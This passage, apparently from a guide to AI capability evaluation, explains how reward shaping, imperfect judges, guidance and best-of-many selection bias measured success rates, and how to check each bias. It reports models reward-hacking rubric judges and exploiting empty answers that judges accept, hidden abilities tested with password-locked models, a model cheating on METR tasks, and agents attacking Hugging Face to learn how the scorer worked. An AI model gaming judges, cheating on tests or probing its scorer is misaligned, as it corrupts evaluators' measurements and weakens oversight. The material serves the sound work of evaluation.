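Evaluators can check several of these premises together with positive controls, such as password-locked models. The controls also provide an estimate of the search's sensitivity, which determines how much evidence a failed search provides that the ability is absent. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. If the search would find the ability 80% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers that chance to about 8%, but if the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%.

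A sensitivity measured this way may be too optimistic, since artificial locks may be easier to undo than natural ones. Redwood Research thinks success on several different kinds of hidden ability would ease that concern considerably. But researchers can hide and recover only abilities they already know how to bring out, so the test can't measure how well a search finds abilities nobody has seen yet.

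## How shaping biases the measured level, and how to check

Reward shaping can make a model look more or less capable than it is. It can overstate capability when partial credit is counted in the reported result, or when the searcher learns to satisfy the judge without eliciting the capability. It can also understate capability by leading the search away from successes that an unshaped search would have found. Because the errors run in both directions, evaluators can't correct for them with a fixed margin and have to check for each one.

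### Partial credit reported as success

The simplest error is to report the average reward as if it were a success rate. If a model passes three of four milestones in every run and never passes the fourth, its average score is 75% but its success rate is zero. Evaluators can check for this error by counting how many of the same runs meet the terminal criterion.

The terminal criterion itself can also reward partial success. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions while a judge model checked each answer against a rubric. They collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. Evaluators can split such criteria into separate questions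 and have a program give credit only when every part is met.

### Searchers that learn the judge's errors

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers may make many on the answers that a search finds, because a wrongly passed answer earns as much reward as a real success. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a large reward model, a model that scores text, in place of human graders. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed

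R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone.

More training data for the judge raises the limit only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the judge and K is the divergence. Doubling the divergence that the data can support therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The theory assumes idealised rewards, but the formula also fitted experiments with judges of up to 4 billion parameters.

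Current judges have the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward it gave kept rising while the score from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. At each checkpoint they calculated the share of the model's newly gained rubric points that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A stronger judge therefore helps a great deal but doesn't remove the problem. Training a larger model against the weak judge made no difference.

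*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging several verdicts reduces the noise, but the search can still exploit the bias. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. Evaluators should check whether the stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's rises, because a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its whole curve up or down.

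Checks have to be frequent. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that training against a judge no stronger than the model went wrong within a few hundred steps. In some experiments they had a stronger model grade 100 fresh answers every 50 steps and updated the judge when those grades fell significantly. The damage was hard to reverse, which is another reason to save copies of the model during a search.

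### Auditing the judge before the search

Evaluators can look for a judge's weaknesses before the search starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, fine-tuned a small model to produce 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace, at different rates. They then trained it on maths problems against seven judges. For each kind of answer, they had calculated the exposure beforehand:

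exposure = N × (how often the model produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

where N is the number of responses per update. With 256 responses, an empty answer that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per update. One that the model produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about one. In the main experiment, the model came to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and the first kind it exploited always had the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Testing the judge alone is therefore not enough, and evaluators should also sample what the searcher tends to produce.

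Without the special fine-tuning, the model almost never gave such answers, and training did not lead it to exploit the judge. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw a search will find first than of how often an ordinary search will find one. But Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Evaluators also use shaping on hard tasks, and GRPO reinforces a lone false success as strongly as a real one.

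### When most flagged successes are false

Rare success also makes each positive verdict less trustworthy. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the share of flagged successes that are real as

πη / [πη + (1 − π)φ]

where π is the true success rate, η is the share of successes that the judge flags, and φ is the share of failures that it flags. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the judge catches 90% of successes. If it also flags 1% of failures, only about 8% of the flagged attempts are real successes. The paper describes a test in which most of the reported successes were refusals that happened to quote the harmful phrase the scorer was looking for.

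*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successes do. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 400 failed attempts. A search that reports success as soon as the judge flags one response will therefore almost always report success over 400 attempts, even if they all failed.

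*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the effect with 6,642 human labels on red-teaming responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. On one target, the method that appeared best, which can try thousands of variations of each request, came last after correction for false positives. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses, and were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges handle well, so it understates their overall accuracy, but it does represent the responses that count towards a success rate.

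Judges can also miss successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that harmless framing around an unchanged harmful response reversed the verdicts of chat-model judges 57% to 100% of the time. Gao recommends reporting the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are real successes) and its recall (the share of real successes that it flags), both measured on human-labelled responses. An estimate of the true rate is then

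flagged rate × precision / recall

If the judge flags 10% of attempts with 60% precision and 75% recall, the estimated true rate is 8%. Correcting for precision alone would give 6%, which is too low. The labelled sample has to come from the same search, and it must include some responses that the judge did not flag, because recall can't be estimated without them.

### Milestones that tell the model what to do next

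Evaluators sometimes show the model the milestones they score it on. The result is then a guided success rate, which measures how often the model succeeds at an easier version of the task.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, reports unguided and guided runs separately. In an unguided run, the model gets only the task. In a guided run, it answers a series of questions that lead to the solution, ending with one that asks for the final answer. In one guided run, GPT-4o was asked which file contained a certain weakness and named the wrong one. The next question named the right file. The model answered everything else correctly, so it scored four out of five on the questions and also got credit for a guided solution. We can't tell from this run whether GPT-4o would have found the file by itself. Without guidance, the models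 of 2024 solved only puzzles that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes.

More recent evidence shows that guidance can also hurt. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the hint that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find the value it needed made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to find it. Evaluators therefore can't correct for guidance by subtracting a fixed amount, and need to run the model with and without it, on equal budgets, and report both success rates.

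A progress score can also guide the model, though less obviously than a list of questions. If the model sees the score during a run, it can try different actions until the number goes up. Hiding the score prevents this, but milestones that only affect training can still teach the model the plan. A sharp fall in success when evaluators remove the milestones from the prompt or hide the score suggests that the model was relying on them.

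### The best of many searches

Suppose evaluators try twenty configurations of a shaped search, each with a true success rate of 10%, and test each one fifty times. A configuration averages five successes, but some will do better by luck. If F(m) is the chance that one configuration gets at most m successes, the chance that all twenty do is F(m)^20. The expected number of successes for the best configuration is therefore

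[1 − F(0)^20] + [1 − F(1)^20] + … + [1 − F(49)^20] ≈ 9.3

or about 19% of its fifty runs. A single configuration has a 12% chance of eight or more successes, but at least one of the twenty will reach eight 93% of the time. With five configurations instead of twenty, the best observed rate would average about 15%.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. In 39% of cases, the top-scoring configuration succeeds in at least ten of its fifty runs, and the exact 95% interval then excludes the true rate. If the configurations differ, the top-scoring one may be better than the rest, but its observed rate will still overstate its true rate on average.

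Evaluators can correct this bias by freezing the winner, running it again on tasks that played no part in the choice, and reporting only the new result. In the example, 200 fresh runs would give about 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. This test matters more for shaped searches than for most, because each milestone, weight and schedule is another setting to try.

Extra tries inside a method can mislead similarly. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared elaborate coding agents with a baseline that retried failed programs up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. The baseline was about as accurate as the best agent, and one of the agents cost over 50 times more than the baseline. Without this baseline, readers might have credited the elaborate designs with a gain that came from retrying.

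### Searches that hide a capability

Shaping can also make the measured level too low. A search may settle on collecting milestones and never finish the task, like policy A in the earlier two-policy example. When this happens, the search's reward rises and then levels off, and most of its transcripts end at the same milestone.

Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar even with the stronger judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers had gained points for including more of the content listed in the rubric but had become less accurate, concise and relevant. Evaluators should therefore compare terminal success before and after the shaped training. If it has fallen, they can return to an earlier saved copy of the model and reduce or remove the bonuses.

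A shaped reward can also push the search away from a route the designer did not foresee. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail. Seven follow the expected route and pass two milestones worth 0.1 each, and the eighth tries something new and passes none. With GRPO's usual normalisation, each of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the eighth gets about −2.6. The update strongly discourages the new route, even though it might have been the better one. Multiplying milestone rates can also underestimate success, because the product misses successes that skip a milestone. Evaluators can look for missed routes by reading successful transcripts from unshaped searches or stronger models. If some of those runs skip a milestone, the reward should give equal credit for an alternative to it.

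Searches also become less varied as they go on. Suppose a task has ten plausible routes, and only one works, but it works every time. A searcher that picks a route at random on each attempt has a 99.5% chance of finding the working one within 50 attempts, while a searcher that has settled on one random route has a 10% chance. Ye and Benton had to stop training early because the model's outputs became too similar, even when the reward came directly from the stronger grader.

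In one run, Lyu and colleagues found that the judge accepted one kind of empty answer more often than the kind the model had settled on. The model had stopped producing the more accepted kind, so training never switched to it. A rare but genuine solution could be lost in the same way. Evaluators should count the distinct approaches among recent attempts and run several separate searches, some of them from copies of the model saved before the variety fell.

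Stopping rules can end a search too early. Suppose every attempt reaches the last milestone and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finishing from there. The progress score is flat, although the model can do the task. If evaluators stop after ten updates of 64 attempts each without improvement, there is a 73% chance that they stop before any attempt succeeds. They should fix the budget in advance or, if they must stop some searches early, continue a random sample of them to the full budget.

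### Milestones that favour one model

Shaping can also bias comparisons between models, in either direction. Suppose model A succeeds 1% of the time without shaping and usually fails at the first stage, while model B succeeds 3% of the time and usually fails at the last. Evaluators who have studied A's failures write detailed milestones for the first stage. The shaped search then gets a lot of useful signal for A but none for B, which already passes those milestones. If A rises to 10% and B stays at 3%, the ranking has reversed because of where the evaluators placed the milestones.

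The same bias can distort a trend across model generations. Suppose three generations of a model succeed 1%, 4% and 16% of the time without shaping. Milestones based on the first generation's failures multiply its success rate by eight and the second's by four, but don't change the third's. The shaped rates are then 8%, 16% and 16%, so progress appears to stop after the second generation, even though the unshaped rate quadruples from the second to the third.

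The judge's accuracy may also differ between models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when models received unaltered harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Evaluators should measure the judge's errors for each model and draw milestones from the failures of all the models. They can then repeat the comparison with a second, independently written list of milestones. If the ranking changes, they should not report it as a difference in capability.

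| Bias | Direction | Symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit reported as success | Up | Good score, no finished runs | Recount under the terminal criterion | Report the two numbers separately |
| Searcher learns the judge's errors | Up | One judge's score rises while a stronger judge's falls | Have people label responses from the search | Correct the rate and improve the judge |
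| Milestones guide the model | Usually up | Success falls when the help is removed | Unguided runs on the same budget | Report guided and unguided rates |
| Best of many searches | Up | The winner does worse when rerun | Fresh runs on new tasks | Report only the fresh result |
| Search settles on milestones | Down | Reward levels off at the same milestone | Compare with an unshaped search | Reduce or remove the bonuses |
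| Unforeseen routes | Down | Successful runs skip milestones | Read successes from other searches | Credit alternative routes |
| Loss of variety | Down | Attempts become alike | Count distinct approaches | Run several separate searches |
| Stopping on flat progress | Down | Search ends well before its budget | Continue some stopped searches | Fix the budget in advance |
| Milestones favour one model | Either | Shaped and unshaped rankings differ | Use a second list of milestones | Draw milestones from every model's failures |

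### Cheating and access to the scorer

Evaluators must also decide how to score runs in which the model cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored those runs:

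| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

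These differences show the effect of scoring rules, not of shaping. But evaluators who use shaping must also decide how to score cheating, both in the reward and in the reported result. A reward that gives credit for cheating will produce more of it. Evaluators should choose both rules before the search and, if cheating is common, show how the result changes under other rules. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so these should be the same in every arm.

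Models may also try to find out how the scorer works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The agents seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Shaping adds checks for an agent to study. Evaluators should run these checks outside the agent's environment and prevent the agent from reading or changing their code, the records they use, or the tasks for the fresh test.

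### What to disclose

A reader can judge a shaped result only with enough information to look for these biases. Publishing the milestones for a dangerous task could help someone carry it out, so evaluators may have to show them only to a trusted reviewer and say publicly that they have done so. A report should otherwise include:

- the terminal criterion, when the evaluators fixed it, and how they scored cheating
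- the reward, including each milestone and its weight, and the judge's precision and recall for each search method
- the budget for each attempt and each search, including tuning, judging and any weakened target
- the number of searches and configurations, including abandoned ones, and the rule for stopping
- every hint that the searcher or the target model received, including any progress score it could see
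- the number of successes and runs in the fresh test, with an interval
- the terminal success rates of the shaped and unshaped searches on the same tasks and budget, with guided runs listed separately
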